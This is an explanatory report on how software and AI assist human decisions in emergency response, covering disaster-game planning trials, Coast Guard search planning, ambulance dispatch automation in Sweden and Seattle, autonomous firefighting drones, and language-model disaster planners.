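A commander who approves an assignment at the end of this chain relies on every step before it. Suppose a drone operator marks a spot as a damaged building, the commander sends two people there, and the operator then realises that it is a water source. Under the AtomicOrchid rules, nobody would tell the commander. HAC-ER records which information each decision depended on. If someone withdraws any of that information, a program looks up the affected assignments and alerts whoever approved them. In tests the alert arrived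 in less than a minute, which gives the commander a chance to use the stop button.

Volunteers used the mapping part after the 2015 Nepal earthquake, but disaster experts, academics and charity volunteers have tried the full system only in guided sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, using the 2010 Haiti earthquake as an example. Most were enthusiastic. The experts disliked how much it relied on smartphones and mobile networks, which a disaster may knock out, and wanted to be able to use voice as well. They also pointed out that responding to an earthquake takes days, and that organisations first have to agree on what information to share.

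### What else changed between the versions

The HAC-ER paper also reports that the two versions used different planners, which is a problem for the comparison between supervising and approving. The on-the-loop version made a new plan after each refusal. The in-the-loop version used a method from *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*, by Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues, who had concluded that simply planning again was inefficient and might produce another plan that people would refuse.

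The planner accounts for possible refusals from the start. It first works out the best plan assuming everyone accepts. Then it goes back through the plan and works out what to propose if particular players refuse, what to propose if they refuse that too, and so on up to a fixed number of rounds. It can therefore avoid a plan that would be excellent if everyone accepted but would fail after one likely refusal.

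The researchers tried both planners in pilot sessions of the on-the-loop version, where headquarters approved nothing. Players refused eight orders from the old planner and none from the new one. With the new planner, they also completed 80% of the tasks, up from 75%, and finished two minutes sooner. In the main trials, refusals fell from 11 to one when headquarters began approving assignments. The pilots suggest that the new planner alone could have caused most of that fall.

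The phones had also changed to show each task on the map, which made it easier to find the target and the partner. Anyone who pressed "refuse" now got an "are you sure?" message with the task's deadline, which the designers added to discourage refusals. A higher acceptance rate may be partly due to the extra effort of refusing.

The headquarters players were researchers at Nottingham who had about half an hour's training with the screens. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the new interface and the different players may have affected the results. They report the gains in acceptance and completion as statistically significant (p = 0.003 for both), but the test treats each assignment as independent. The assignments came from only two groups of players in each version, and a group that cooperated well would have raised the figures for all of its assignments.

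The number of targets in the on-the-loop sessions is uncertain. Their 71.8% rescue rate fits 23 rescues out of 32 targets, or 16 targets per session, while the in-the-loop sessions had 20 each. The HAC-ER paper gives 20 targets in each of the four sessions, which would lower the on-the-loop rate to 57.5% and make approval look considerably better by comparison. Sixteen is more likely, because the earlier papers describe four targets of each of the four types.

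Because so much changed at once, the trials can't show that approving each assignment works better than supervising. They do give good reason to think that a person needs a quick, specific way to correct the software under either arrangement. The researchers could have added the "keep" and "stop" buttons to the on-the-loop version, so that orders went out immediately and headquarters stepped in only when it saw a problem. A fair test of approval would give both groups the same planner, phones and buttons, and change only whether orders waited for approval.

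It would also have to measure how long teams wait for orders. In one on-the-loop episode, a pair got its next order seven seconds after dropping off a target. In the in-the-loop episode where headquarters had already chosen target 36, the approved order went out after 18 seconds, 12 of which passed before anyone asked for a plan. The 11-second difference mattered little in a 30-minute game where headquarters approved an assignment about every minute and a half. It could matter more in a service as busy as London's ambulance service in 1992, which was taking a call roughly every 40 seconds.

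## Search and rescue at sea: software finds the search plan, the coordinator decides when to stop

People planning a search at sea have much more time to check the plan than an ambulance service does, because an aircraft or ship may follow one search pattern for hours. The US Coast Guard plans these searches with the Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS). The mission coordinator, whose role resembles an incident commander's, supplies the assumptions, and the program works out where to look. The Coast Guard handled 6,705 search and rescue cases in fiscal 2025 and counted 2,242 lives saved, though in many of those cases rescuers presumably already knew where the boat was.

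*Advances in Search and Rescue at Sea*, a 2012 history of the subject, traces the method to the 1950s, when the Coast Guard put the mathematics of searching into its manual. Around 1970, the Coast Guard began doing the manual's calculations by computer. In 1974, it introduced a program that kept a map of probabilities and revised it after every failed search. SAROPS, which has better models of wind and current, replaced that program in January 2007.

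### Thousands of simulated castaways

*Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (Kratzke, Stone and Frost, 2010) describes how the program works. The coordinator's staff first sort the reports, which often contradict each other, into scenarios, each a consistent story of what may have happened. The simplest scenario has a last known position and time, each with a margin of error. A voyage scenario has a route instead, and the program assumes that the trouble could have started at any point along it.

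Users can also mark a hazard, meaning a place and period in which trouble was more likely, and give it an intensity of up to 10. On a nine-hour voyage, each hour normally has a one in nine chance of being when things went wrong. If a user marks one hour as a hazard of intensity 10, that hour's chance rises to 10/18, or 56%.

The user then gives each scenario a weight, and the weights must add up to 1. For each scenario the program creates 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 particles, which are simulated objects that each have their own path and a small share of the probability. Currents carry each particle at their full speed, while the wind pushes it at a fraction of the wind's speed, often at an angle to the wind. Forecasts are never exact, so the program adds random errors to the wind and current for each particle. The particles gradually spread out, and a coloured map shows how much probability lies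 in each square of sea.

Users also estimate whether the missing person is in a raft or in the water, because the wind moves a raft much further and crews can see it more easily. A failed search changes this estimate as well as the estimate of the person's location. In an invented example, the two possibilities start out equally likely, and a search would spot a raft 90% of the time but a swimmer only 30%. If the crew finds nothing, the chance that the person is in a raft falls from 50% to 12.5%.

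### Dividing the search between two areas

To place an aircraft, the program needs its sweep width, roughly the width of the strip of sea that the aircraft searches effectively. The sweep width times the distance flown is the swept area, and the swept area divided by the size of the search area is the coverage. A helicopter flying at 90 knots for two hours has 153 nautical miles of useful track, after the Coast Guard's standard 15% deduction for manoeuvring and checking sightings. With tracks a mile apart, it can search 153 square miles. If its sweep width is half a mile, the coverage is 0.5.

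The program first estimates the chance of detecting an object in the area as 1 − exp(−coverage). Coverage of 0.5 gives 39%, 1 gives 63% and 2 gives 86%, so each extra hour in the same place adds less than the one before.

Now take two areas of equal size, with a 0.7 probability that the person is in the first and 0.3 that the person is in the second. The available aircraft can provide a total coverage of 2. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the coverages of the two areas, the probability of success is

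0.7 [1 − exp(−*z*₁)] + 0.3 [1 − exp(−*z*₂)], where *z*₁ + *z*₂ = 2

Extra coverage adds at a rate of 0.7 exp(−*z*₁) per unit in the first area and 0.3 exp(−*z*₂) in the second. While one rate is higher, moving effort to that area helps. The rates are equal when *z*₁ exceeds *z*₂ by ln(7/3), about 0.85, so the best split is 1.42 and 0.58.

| Coverage of first / second area | Chance of success | Probabilities of the two areas after failure |
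|---|---|---|
| 2 / 0 | 60.5% | 24% / 76% |
| 1 / 1 | 63.2% | 70% / 30% |
| 1.42 / 0.58 | 66.3% | 50% / 50% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each area's probability by the chance that the search would have missed someone there, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After the best search fails, the missing person is equally likely to be in either area. A coordinator still using the first map would send the next helicopter back to the first area, although there is no longer any reason to prefer it.

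In this example, the optimiser's best split gains only about three percentage points over an even one, and that gain depends on the weights being right. If the coordinator believes the wrong scenario and the person is really more likely to be in the second area, by 0.7 to 0.3, the same split would succeed only 53.4% of the time, almost ten points worse than an even split.

The actual planning problem is harder because each aircraft must fly parallel tracks inside a rectangle, and the rectangles may not overlap. The software starts a rectangle at the most likely square, then adds or removes rows and columns as long as that improves the result. After placing every aircraft, it shifts and reshapes the rectangles, and sometimes moves one elsewhere to look for a better arrangement. When time runs out or the user stops it, the software returns the best plan it has found, though a better one may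 exist.

*A^SAR* (2025) presents a newer planner that finds a path within a chosen margin of the best one. Its developers tested it on simulated searches in four Canadian settings, including the Bay of Fundy and the Arctic Ocean. It also has a different aim, to minimise the expected time until detection. For someone in cold water, a plan likely to succeed in the first hour may be better than one with a slightly higher chance of success by nightfall.

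### What the program doesn't decide

SAROPS is closest to level 4 on the ten-point scale of automation, where software suggests one option. A U.S. Coast Guard fact sheet describes the allocation of craft as automated, but the software only recommends a pattern for each craft, which the coordinator can accept or redraw. As with STaC, the software works out the details within a structure that people set.

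Much of that frame depends on judgement. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), which applies the same theory to a lost airliner, calls the starting probabilities subjective. A coordinator can't look up in a table how much to believe a caller who may have seen a flare. Users can also draw in winds and currents by hand, which is useful if a boat on the scene reports different conditions from the forecast.

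The probability of success that Kratzke and colleagues describe doesn't account for danger to the searchers, unlike the invented score for the collapsed building, which had a weight for rescuers' lives. The planner places whatever craft the user lists, for as long as the user says they can stay, so someone has to decide beforehand whether a helicopter should fly, given the weather. This division of work is sensible as long as nobody assumes that the plan with the highest probability of success is safe to fly.

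### The lobsterman and the broken handle

On 24 July 2013 a helicopter crew rescued John Aldridge, a lobsterman who had fallen from his boat off Long Island. CBS News' *Fisherman rescued offshore from Long Island* reports that he spent 11 hours in the water. The searchers had spent part of that time looking in the wrong place.

Aldridge had taken the first watch while the boat, the Anna Mary, ran on autopilot towards its traps. When his partner, Anthony Sosinski, found him missing, the boat was 60 miles south of Montauk Point, according to a local report reposted by Saving Seafood. Aldridge could have fallen overboard almost anywhere along the way, and he would have started drifting from that point. At an assumed speed of 6 knots, a boat covers 54 nautical miles in nine hours. Narrowing the time of the fall to a single hour would cut the stretch where he could have started drifting to six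 nautical miles.

Sosinski found the evidence for this on deck: somebody had moved the coolers, one had a snapped handle, and the lobster tanks had begun to fill. Peninsula Daily News' *He spent 12 hours in open water as the Coast Guard looked* (2014), a reprint of the New York Times account, explains that Aldridge was filling the tanks so that the water would be cold when they reached the first traps, a few miles further on. The broken handle therefore suggested how he fell and roughly when. 27 East's *In 'A Speck In The Sea,' A Montauk Fisherman Recounts An Experience* reports that Sosinski's estimate of the time helped the Coast Guard draw the search grid that brought the helicopter over Aldridge.

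Accounts of the rescue credit different parts of the effort. The Suffolk Times' *Southold native's rescue recounted in Sunday NYT* says the searchers were in the wrong area until Pete Winters, a civilian search controller, pieced together the location. Metron's *An Overboard Long Island Lobsterman* says SAROPS "led the Coast Guard to the rescue", but Metron developed the program's mapping and planning components and has an interest in saying so. The accounts are compatible, because a program can calculate a search area from a time and a route far better than a person can, but SAROPS could not have detected the clue of the handle.

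The case is good evidence that a wrong starting assumption can misdirect a search, and that people can correct it while the search is under way. It is little evidence of how often they do, because Aldridge survived long enough for the correction to matter. When a search stays in the wrong place until the end, there is rarely a survivor who can explain where it should have gone.

### Why a low probability doesn't settle when to stop

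Only certain officials may suspend an active search. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 037/26* (2026), a service-wide message about new search rules, lists these officials separately from mission coordinators. One person might hold both roles, but running a search doesn't seem to automatically give someone the power to suspend it.

These officials can see the program's estimate of the probability that the next search will succeed. That estimate depends on assumptions that the failed searches have put in doubt, so the officials can't rely on a fixed cutoff, such as 5%, to decide when to stop.

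The scenario weights have to add up to 1, so the program gives no probability to the person being somewhere that none of the scenarios covers. Imagine that the coordinator in the two-area example privately thinks there is a 10% chance of this. The aircraft search three times, each time with a total coverage of 2, and find nothing. Ignoring drift, here is how the numbers change:

| Failed searches | Chance that every scenario is wrong | Chance the program gives the next search | Chance allowing for wrong scenarios |
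|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 66% | 60% |
| 1 | 25% | 63% | 48% |
| 2 | 47% | 63% | 33% |
| 3 | 71% | 63% | 18% |

The program's figure hardly changes, because after each failed search the program still places the person in one of the two areas. By the third failure, the figure is more than three times too high. Before giving up or sending the aircraft back to the same water, it may be right to question the scenarios again, as Winters and Sosinski did.

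The program's figure can also fall because drift spreads the particles over more sea, which has little to do with whether the search is hopeless. If both areas became four times as large, the same aircraft would provide a coverage of only 0.25 in each, and the chance of success would drop to 22%. Four times as many aircraft would bring it back to 63%. In that case the low number reflects a shortage of aircraft, and an official who treated it as a reason to stop would be judging whether the person was worth looking for by the size of the fleet.

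SAROPS can also underestimate the chance that a missing person is still in an area crews have already searched. It treats every pass as an independent chance to see the person, so if each of two passes has a 50% chance of success, it calculates a 25% chance that both will fail. But if the first crew missed a man because he was wearing dark clothes in rough water, the second may well miss him for the same reason.

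Even a perfect probability of detection would not settle the hardest question, which is whether to keep searching. SAROPS receives water temperatures for estimating survival time, but its probability of success measures the chance of finding the object, whether or not the person is alive. An official might reasonably continue with a 5% chance of finding someone who is probably alive and stop with a 40% chance of recovering a body, especially if the weather is getting worse for the crews. The official has to weigh a small chance of saving one person against the danger to the crews and the other calls the search aircraft might otherwise answer.

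### A new interface and more discretion

The Coast Guard has been replacing the software since 2024, mostly out of necessity. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 434/24* (2024) warned that version 2.5 would become unusable because its mapping software was obsolete. Version 3.0 runs in a web browser. The message promised a simpler workflow and faster performance but mentioned no change to how the program calculates a search. In May 2025, the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 223/25* (2025) expected version 3.0 to be fully operational between July and September, with 2.5 still the only version authorised for real searches. The service then planned a contract to maintain and refine the web version from about April 2026, according to HigherGov's *SAROPS Engineering and Development*.

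Planners and mission coordinators have to practise on drift scenarios every quarter. Since 2025, some of these exercises have come from a national programme that gives every command centre the same case. The exercises resemble one of Bainbridge's remedies for lost skill, regular practice on a simulator. They keep people used to choosing inputs and questioning the results, but because people do them in SAROPS, they probably do less to maintain the ability to plan a search without the program.

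A bigger change came in February 2026. Coast Guard policy had required staff to assume distress for certain kinds of alert, but they must now judge how serious an emergency is from all the circumstances. Shapiro (2026), in *Coast Guard begins modernizing search and rescue policy*, calls this "commander-led risk management". It should let coordinators avoid sending crews out for obvious false alarms, but it also removes a rule that favored searching. If a coordinator wrongly decides that nobody is in distress, there may be no search for SAROPS to plan. The February message also brought back proficiency requirements that the service had waived, with a deadline of 30 September 2026.

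### Hours to question a plan

The coordinator of a search at sea usually handles a few craft, each of which follows one pattern for hours. This leaves far more time than AtomicOrchid's headquarters had to ask why a search rectangle lies so far east, change a weight and run the planner again. While the aircraft are out, the coordinator's staff can phone the marina or go back over a witness's story. What they learn can change the next plan or, if it is urgent enough, divert an aircraft from the current one.

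Because the pace is slow, a bad plan also lasts for hours, with little sign that it is bad. London's allocators heard from angry callers within minutes, but a crew searching the wrong patch of ocean sees the same empty water as a crew that has just missed someone. Time to check the plan helps only if the coordinator uses it to look for evidence from outside the program.

Newer systems may leave the coordinator less time to review a plan. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling of Man Overboard incident* (2026) describes a drone that can re-estimate the search area on board while it flies, using very little computing power. This could keep it close to someone who is drifting faster than forecast. But if the drone also changed its route with each new estimate, the coordinator could not inspect each new plan before the drone followed it, and could only check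 the starting point and set limits on where it may fly.

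## Dispatch centres today: which assignments software makes alone

An ambulance dispatcher has seconds to question a plan, while a coordinator running a search at sea may have hours. Dispatch software typically works out which units could go, and a person then sends the order with a click. In Sweden, software sends the order itself for most of the calls that need the fastest response.

### From a phone call to a recommended unit

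Control rooms use computer-aided dispatch, which generally gets from a call to an order like this:

1. The call taker enters the address and asks set questions. The answers give the call a type, such as a fall or a house fire.
2. The service's response plan lists what to send to that type of call. A house fire might get three engines, a ladder truck and an ambulance.
3. The software finds free units of the right kind and estimates how long each would take to arrive.
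4. It shows the dispatcher a recommendation.
5. The dispatcher accepts it or picks something else, and the order goes out.

The Seattle Office of City Auditor's *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (2022) describes the city fire department's dispatch software, which recommends types of unit based on the reported problem and the location. The software vendor Knogin describes a product that ranks units using live vehicle positions, shift records and crews' qualifications. When the dispatcher accepts a recommendation, the software generates the order. This is level 5 on the ten-point scale of automation, as in London in 1992, except that a dispatcher rather than a call taker approves the recommendation.

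The call type and the response plan probably affect the assignment more than the software's ranking of ambulances does. Someone wrote the plan long before the call, and the call taker chooses the type from what a frightened person says. If a caller says her father fell when he actually collapsed, the software may rank the ambulances correctly for a fall. The dispatcher then has no reason to reject the recommendation, because it is sensible for the call type on record.

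### Sweden: an order in under two seconds

The state-commissioned company SOS Alarm answers all of Sweden's 112 calls. It also dispatches the ambulances in 17 of the country's 21 healthcare regions, according to *Quantifying discrepancies between EMS time intervals in the Swedish Registry*. Hill, Lederman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 SOS Alarm dispatchers for *Stewarding scarce response capacity* and explained the priorities dispatchers work with. In *From manual routines to life-saving automation*, Fredman and Byrsell describe which of these priorities the software handles.

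| Priority | Meaning | Who releases the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Immediately life-threatening | Software, in most cases |
| 1B | Otherwise life-threatening, or potentially so | Software where local conditions suit it, otherwise a dispatcher |
| 2A | Urgent, but normally without lights and sirens | A dispatcher |
| 2B | Urgent, with more room to consider resources and cover | A dispatcher |
| 3 | Can wait | A dispatcher |

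The row for 1B gives SOS Alarm's recommendation, which may differ from what each region does today. For 1A, the software usually sends an ambulance as soon as the call-taker sets the priority. This used to take a dispatcher 20 to 30 seconds and now takes less than two seconds. SOS Alarm has built up the system since 2019, running live pilots before extending it across the country.

*Comparison of dispatching after motor vehicle accidents* found that in 2023 the control room in Essen, Germany, took an average of 1 minute 44 seconds to alert a unit after receiving a call about a road accident. Saving 18 to 28 seconds through automatic release would shorten that by 17 to 27 percent. Much of the remaining time is presumably spent finding out what has happened and where. Dispatch took about a minute longer when a car's emergency-call service phoned the control room on behalf of the people in the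 crash than when those people called directly. Relaying the message through another person may therefore add more time than automatic release saves.

SOS Alarm has also automated alerts to volunteers trained in resuscitation, who can sometimes reach a patient before the ambulance. Dispatchers started these alerts by hand until a 2024 pilot in three regions showed that the software could do it. Every Swedish dispatch centre treats a patient who is unconscious and breathing abnormally as a suspected cardiac arrest. The software can therefore send both an ambulance and volunteers after a caller answers two questions, before a dispatcher makes any decision.

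Byrsell works for SOS Alarm and Fredman for Heartrunner, which is involved in the volunteer alerts, so both have an interest in the system's success. The two-second figure is easy to believe. They also write that ambulances arrive significantly sooner and that patient safety has not suffered, but they give no numbers for either claim or for how often the software sends the wrong ambulance.

This is probably closest to level 7 on the ten-point scale, since the call taker in effect releases the ambulance by setting the priority, and a dispatcher can only correct the choice afterwards. A correction in the first minute causes little delay because the crew has barely left. But the dispatcher must know where the other ambulances are, and London's allocators no longer did. Sweden's dispatchers still assign ambulances to the less urgent calls themselves, which probably keeps their knowledge of the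 fleet up to date.

### When the nearest ambulance is the wrong one

In a hypothetical county, two ambulances are free, one in a town and one in a village, when someone on the road between them needs help. The town ambulance could arrive in 5 minutes and the village ambulance in 8. Whichever goes will be busy for an hour, during which the town has a 40% chance of a life-threatening call and the village has a 5% chance. Either ambulance takes 4 minutes to reach a call in its own area and 16 to reach one in the other, so sending the local ambulance away adds 12 minutes to a later patient's wait.

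| Minutes | Send the town ambulance | Send the village ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| This patient's wait | 5 | 8 |
| Expected extra wait for a later patient | 0.40 × 12 = 4.8 | 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 |
| Total | 9.8 | 8.6 |

A minute matters more to some patients than to others. Let *w* be how much a minute matters to this patient compared with a later one. The total weighted delay is 5*w* + 4.8 minutes if the town ambulance goes and 8*w* + 0.6 minutes if the village ambulance goes. If every minute counts equally (*w* = 1), the village ambulance should go, although it is further away. When *w* is above 1.4, the town ambulance is the better choice. The nearest ambulance should therefore go to a patient whose heart has stopped but probably not to one with a broken wrist.

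This helps explain why Sweden could automate the most serious calls first. For a 1A patient, *w* is so high that sending the nearest suitable ambulance is nearly always right, which leaves a person little to decide. A 2B call is less dangerous but harder to allocate, because the best choice of ambulance depends on what might happen elsewhere in the next hour.

Even for an urgent call, the best ambulance may be one that isn't free yet. Dispatchers in Hill and colleagues' study described weighing whether to send a distant ambulance at once or wait for a nearer one that was about to become free. If the distant one is 20 minutes away, and the nearer one will be free in 5 minutes and then take 6 to arrive, waiting saves 9 minutes. But the nearer crew may be held up at the hospital. A program that considers only free ambulances sends the distant one.

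The dispatchers also worried about patients just below the top priority. One told Hill and colleagues, "A 2A is, in our world, a priority 1 without blue lights." Hill and colleagues reported that these calls pile up while ambulances are out on the most urgent ones. A dispatcher watching the queue may know that one of the patients is getting worse, and Hill and colleagues want safeguards for this kind of judgement wherever dispatch is automated. The interviews show how dispatchers think about these trade-offs, but not whether dispatchers make them better than a program would.

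### Moving ambulances before the next call

Relocation software tries to repair the gaps that each assignment leaves, by recommending that a free ambulance wait somewhere else. One common method estimates how many urgent calls each ambulance would allow the service to reach in time. If each ambulance is busy a fraction *q* of the time, and an area has *d* urgent calls a day, the *k*th ambulance within reach of that area adds

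*d* (1 − *q*) *q*ᵏ⁻¹

calls a day. The last factor is the chance that all the other ambulances there are busy, since the extra one only helps when they are.

In another invented example, a town with 10 urgent calls a day has two ambulances, and a rural district with 5 has none. Each ambulance is busy 40% of the time. The town's second ambulance is needed only when the first is busy, so it covers an extra 10 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 2.4, calls a day. In the district it would cover 5 × 0.6, or 3, so the software recommends moving it.

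If ambulances are instead busy 70% of the time, the second ambulance adds 2.1 calls in the town but would add only 1.5 in the district, so the software recommends keeping both in town. The district loses its cover on the days when the service is busiest, because the score counts calls and the town has more of them. The dispatchers in Hill and colleagues' study instead tried to protect minimum cover across the whole region. A service could write the same rule into the software as a constraint, but somebody has to decide that rural patients should have this cover even if fewer calls are reached in time overall.

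The formula also treats each ambulance as busy independently of the others. A queue outside one hospital can hold up several at once, which makes a second or third ambulance in the same area less useful than calculated. Better demand forecasts would also help, and King's College London has suggested that the London Ambulance Service use aggregate mobile phone location data to see where crowds are forming.

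Swedish dispatchers already relocate ambulances by hand. Some give a crew a planned, non-urgent assignment towards a poorly covered area, so the ambulance does useful work as it moves and they can still interrupt the assignment for something serious. Software designed only to fill gaps in cover could send crews back and forth all night for small gains, much as AtomicOrchid's planner kept changing players' partners.

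Human approval is better suited to relocating ambulances than to dispatching them to emergencies, because no patient is waiting while the dispatcher decides. However, a bad relocation is harder to notice, because nobody complains until someone in the district the ambulance left needs one.

### What the people in control rooms would hand over

American control rooms are mostly looking at artificial intelligence for work other than making assignments. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals in which 42% of 911 centres were found to be using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure combines centres that rely on AI every day with others that are only considering it. Some respondents may also work at the same centre, so the figure may be a rough guide to the number of centres.

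Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency calls. They broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff. Official advice is similar. *How is AI being integrated into emergency communications centers (ECCs)?* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes AI as a decision-support tool. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, interviewed 14 leaders of 911 services and visited four sites. The uses it lists include transcription, translation and reducing non-emergency calls, but also triage (sorting calls by urgency).

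Some centres have begun using software to handle non-emergency calls. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Westcomm Regional Dispatch is introducing a multilingual system in phases. Handling these calls carries risks, though it may seem safe to hand over because it doesn't involve choosing an ambulance. A mistranslated symptom can put a call in the wrong category, and someone who rings the non-emergency line may be having an emergency. The software therefore needs a reliable way to pass such a caller to a person quickly.

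### Seattle: prompts to send callers to a nurse

In Seattle, AI influences whether some 911 callers get an ambulance straight away. Beekman (2026) revealed in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that software from the Danish company Corti monitors all of the fire department's emergency medical calls. If it classifies a caller's problem as minor, it shows the dispatcher a message suggesting a transfer to a nurse line in Texas. The department began using these live prompts in December 2023 without telling callers.

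American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the nurse line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send the patient to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. Ambulances normally have to arrive within the city's time limits, but in 2022 the department exempted those the nurses order. The same year, before the AI prompts began, 71-year-old Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for one, despite calling 911 back several times. She was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, and AMR settled the case in 2026.

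A dispatcher's choice of category thus affects whether the fire department keeps the call, as well as the patient's place in a queue. Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* quotes the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, telling the city council in September 2026 that transferred calls "are now out of our system". The city doesn't track how long those patients wait. If a dispatcher transfers someone by mistake, the fire department probably won't notice unless the patient calls again.

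Scoggins said that the city was short of ambulances and fire crews as calls rose, and that dispatchers still decide whether to make the transfer. The department doesn't penalise them for ignoring a prompt. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) quotes Rob Saka, a council member, as wanting people to stay in the loop "end to end in the journey". The arrangement only partly meets that wish, because a dispatcher approves each transfer but the city's involvement then ends, even though the patient may still be waiting for an ambulance.

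After the prompts began, calls sent to the nurse line rose by 32%. (A Corti news release had put the increase at 50%, which the department later corrected.) The prompts may have caused much of this rise, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove it. The extra transfers could free ambulances for sicker patients, but they could also endanger callers who needed an ambulance themselves. In May 2026 the department had no measurements that could distinguish between these outcomes. The University of Washington is now evaluating the program.

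Some dispatchers used the nurse line much more than others, and the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, had hoped that the prompts would make them more consistent. The prompts didn't have that effect, which suggests that dispatchers don't all simply obey the software. But their checking may be uneven, with some accepting nearly every prompt and others hardly any.

The live prompts that the department has described only suggest referring callers to the nurse line. If the software misses a minor case, the caller gets the ordinary response, but if it wrongly flags a serious case as minor and the dispatcher agrees, the patient may wait for hours. Sayre said in 2025 that the next step was to use the system for more serious calls as well. Danish research had found that Corti's software recognised cardiac arrest faster than dispatchers did, but with more false alarms. A false alarm takes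 an ambulance away from others, but it is much safer for the caller than having a serious case treated as minor.

In 2019, a Seattle technology officer told the city's fire department that using AI on medical calls could worsen bias, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She recommended precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but little seems to have come of them. Her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026).

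Her concern looks reasonable given Scoggins's description of the software. He said that it can respond to a caller's words, pace and tone, all of which may differ in someone with a strong accent or a speech disability. Nobody has published error rates for different groups of callers, so there is no evidence on whether the prompts are biased. Some experts want the department to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation.

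The city has since examined a different Corti product more openly. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers an app that transcribes conversations between paramedics and patients. Crews tell patients about the app beforehand, and patients can refuse it. Crews also check the transcript before anything goes into the medical record. The app has more published safeguards than the software that influences who gets an ambulance, though the app itself has little influence on that decision.

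Kettle, the council member who leads the public safety committee, wants the city to track ambulances that the nurses order and to consider time limits for them. AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025, so it would have to agree to any change before the contract ends. Tracking would at least give the department a chance to find a misdirected patient and send help, which a dispatcher's approval at the start of the call can't do.

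### Drones that launch themselves

Firefighters may soon have machines that set off before anyone reports a fire. In June 2026, three teams went to Nenana, Alaska, for the finals of an autonomous firefighting contest. According to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026), each team had to watch a large area for eight hours, then find and put out up to three small fires without human intervention. XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* lists the grand prize as $3.5 million.

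The teams' systems all detect a possible fire, confirm it and then drop something on it:

- **Anduril** combines readings from a ground tower and aircraft. When its software is satisfied that a fire is real, it sends the closest suppression drone, which checks the location on the way and drops balls of fire retardant.
- **AURA Foresight** puts cameras on raised lifts to look for smoke. A small drone investigates with a thermal camera and laser rangefinder, and after it confirms the fire, the software coordinates larger drones to put it out.
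- **Dryad** uses solar-powered sensors among the trees to detect gases from smouldering material. One drone locates the fire with an infrared camera, then another drops water.

If these systems wait for a person, the drone could arrive too late to be useful, because it can carry enough to put out a fire in its first minutes but not an established one. The same delay would only make a fire engine's job harder. Sending the closest drone also has the same drawback as sending the closest ambulance, because a second fire may start in the area it has just left.

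By 1 July, XPRIZE had described the tests and a live water-drop demonstration, but it had not named a winner or included detection times or false-alarm counts in its recap. The tests therefore show that teams can assemble such systems and take them into the field, but they don't show how reliably the systems put out fires. XPRIZE also chose a remote site, partly to reduce the hazards to people on the ground. Near a town, the software would have to distinguish wildfires from harmless fires such as barbecues, and a drone might encounter a firefighting helicopter.

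If software launches a drone, someone would need to be able to recall it. In Alaska, a university drone centre managed the surrounding airspace, but XPRIZE doesn't explain who could recall the drone. Under the ordinary rules of incident command, the first responder to arrive takes command, but those rules don't settle who could recall a drone that may arrive before any responder. A fire service would have to name someone in advance and give that person a live view and a stop button.

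The best moment to use that button is probably after the first drone has confirmed the fire and before the second drops its load. Software alone could decide to send the first drone, because little is lost if the alarm is false. For the drop, it could show a duty officer the pictures while the second drone is in flight, and go ahead unless the officer objects. This would be level 6. It would add almost no delay, but it would protect people on the ground only if the officer was watching.

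## Language-model agents that draft response plans

Conventional planning programs require someone to state the problem in a form they can calculate with, such as STaC's strategy language or the weighted scenarios in SAROPS. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to generate text, can start from ordinary words, such as a 911 transcript or a commander's order that nobody goes under the west wall until the shoring holds. It can also draft several plans in seconds and rewrite one when the commander objects.

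A commander who uses a language model instead of an optimiser loses the guarantee that the plan will obey every constraint the software has been given. An optimiser discards any plan that breaks one. A language model writes a plan that plausibly follows from its instructions, so including a rule makes a forbidden assignment less likely but doesn't exclude it. *Large Language Model-based Optimization for Wireless Communication* (2026) therefore considers direct answers from a language model more suitable where the constraints are flexible or an approximate solution will do. In *Autonomous Collaborative Scheduling of Time-dependent UAVs, Workers and Vehicles for Crowdsensing* (2025), researchers tested several leading models on post-disaster scheduling, and the models failed to account for all the constraints. Models have improved since then, but a plan still needs a separate check if breaking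 a rule could kill somebody.

### Three plans for a landslide

An early example is *DisasterResponseGPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2023), from the US Army Research Laboratory. It puts FEMA guidance and sample plans into a chatbot's instructions. The user describes the emergency, the main objective and the available teams, and the chatbot returns three plans. The user then picks one and uses ordinary language to request changes. The whole process takes a few minutes.

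The researchers tested it on one fictional emergency, in which an earthquake sets off a landslide that destroys houses and blocks the main road into a small Californian city. Cracks in the hill suggest that more of it may fall. The commander has an excavation team, two search units with dogs, a medical team and a geotechnical team. The main objective is to reopen the road.

Goecks and Waytowich compared one human plan with the final plans from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, and called the results comparable. They do not report using independent judges. The plans also differed in ways that could matter to survivors. The human planner assigned one dog unit to survivors beyond a blocked road, sending it into the city by another route. Of the three models, only GPT-3.5 assigned anyone to those survivors.

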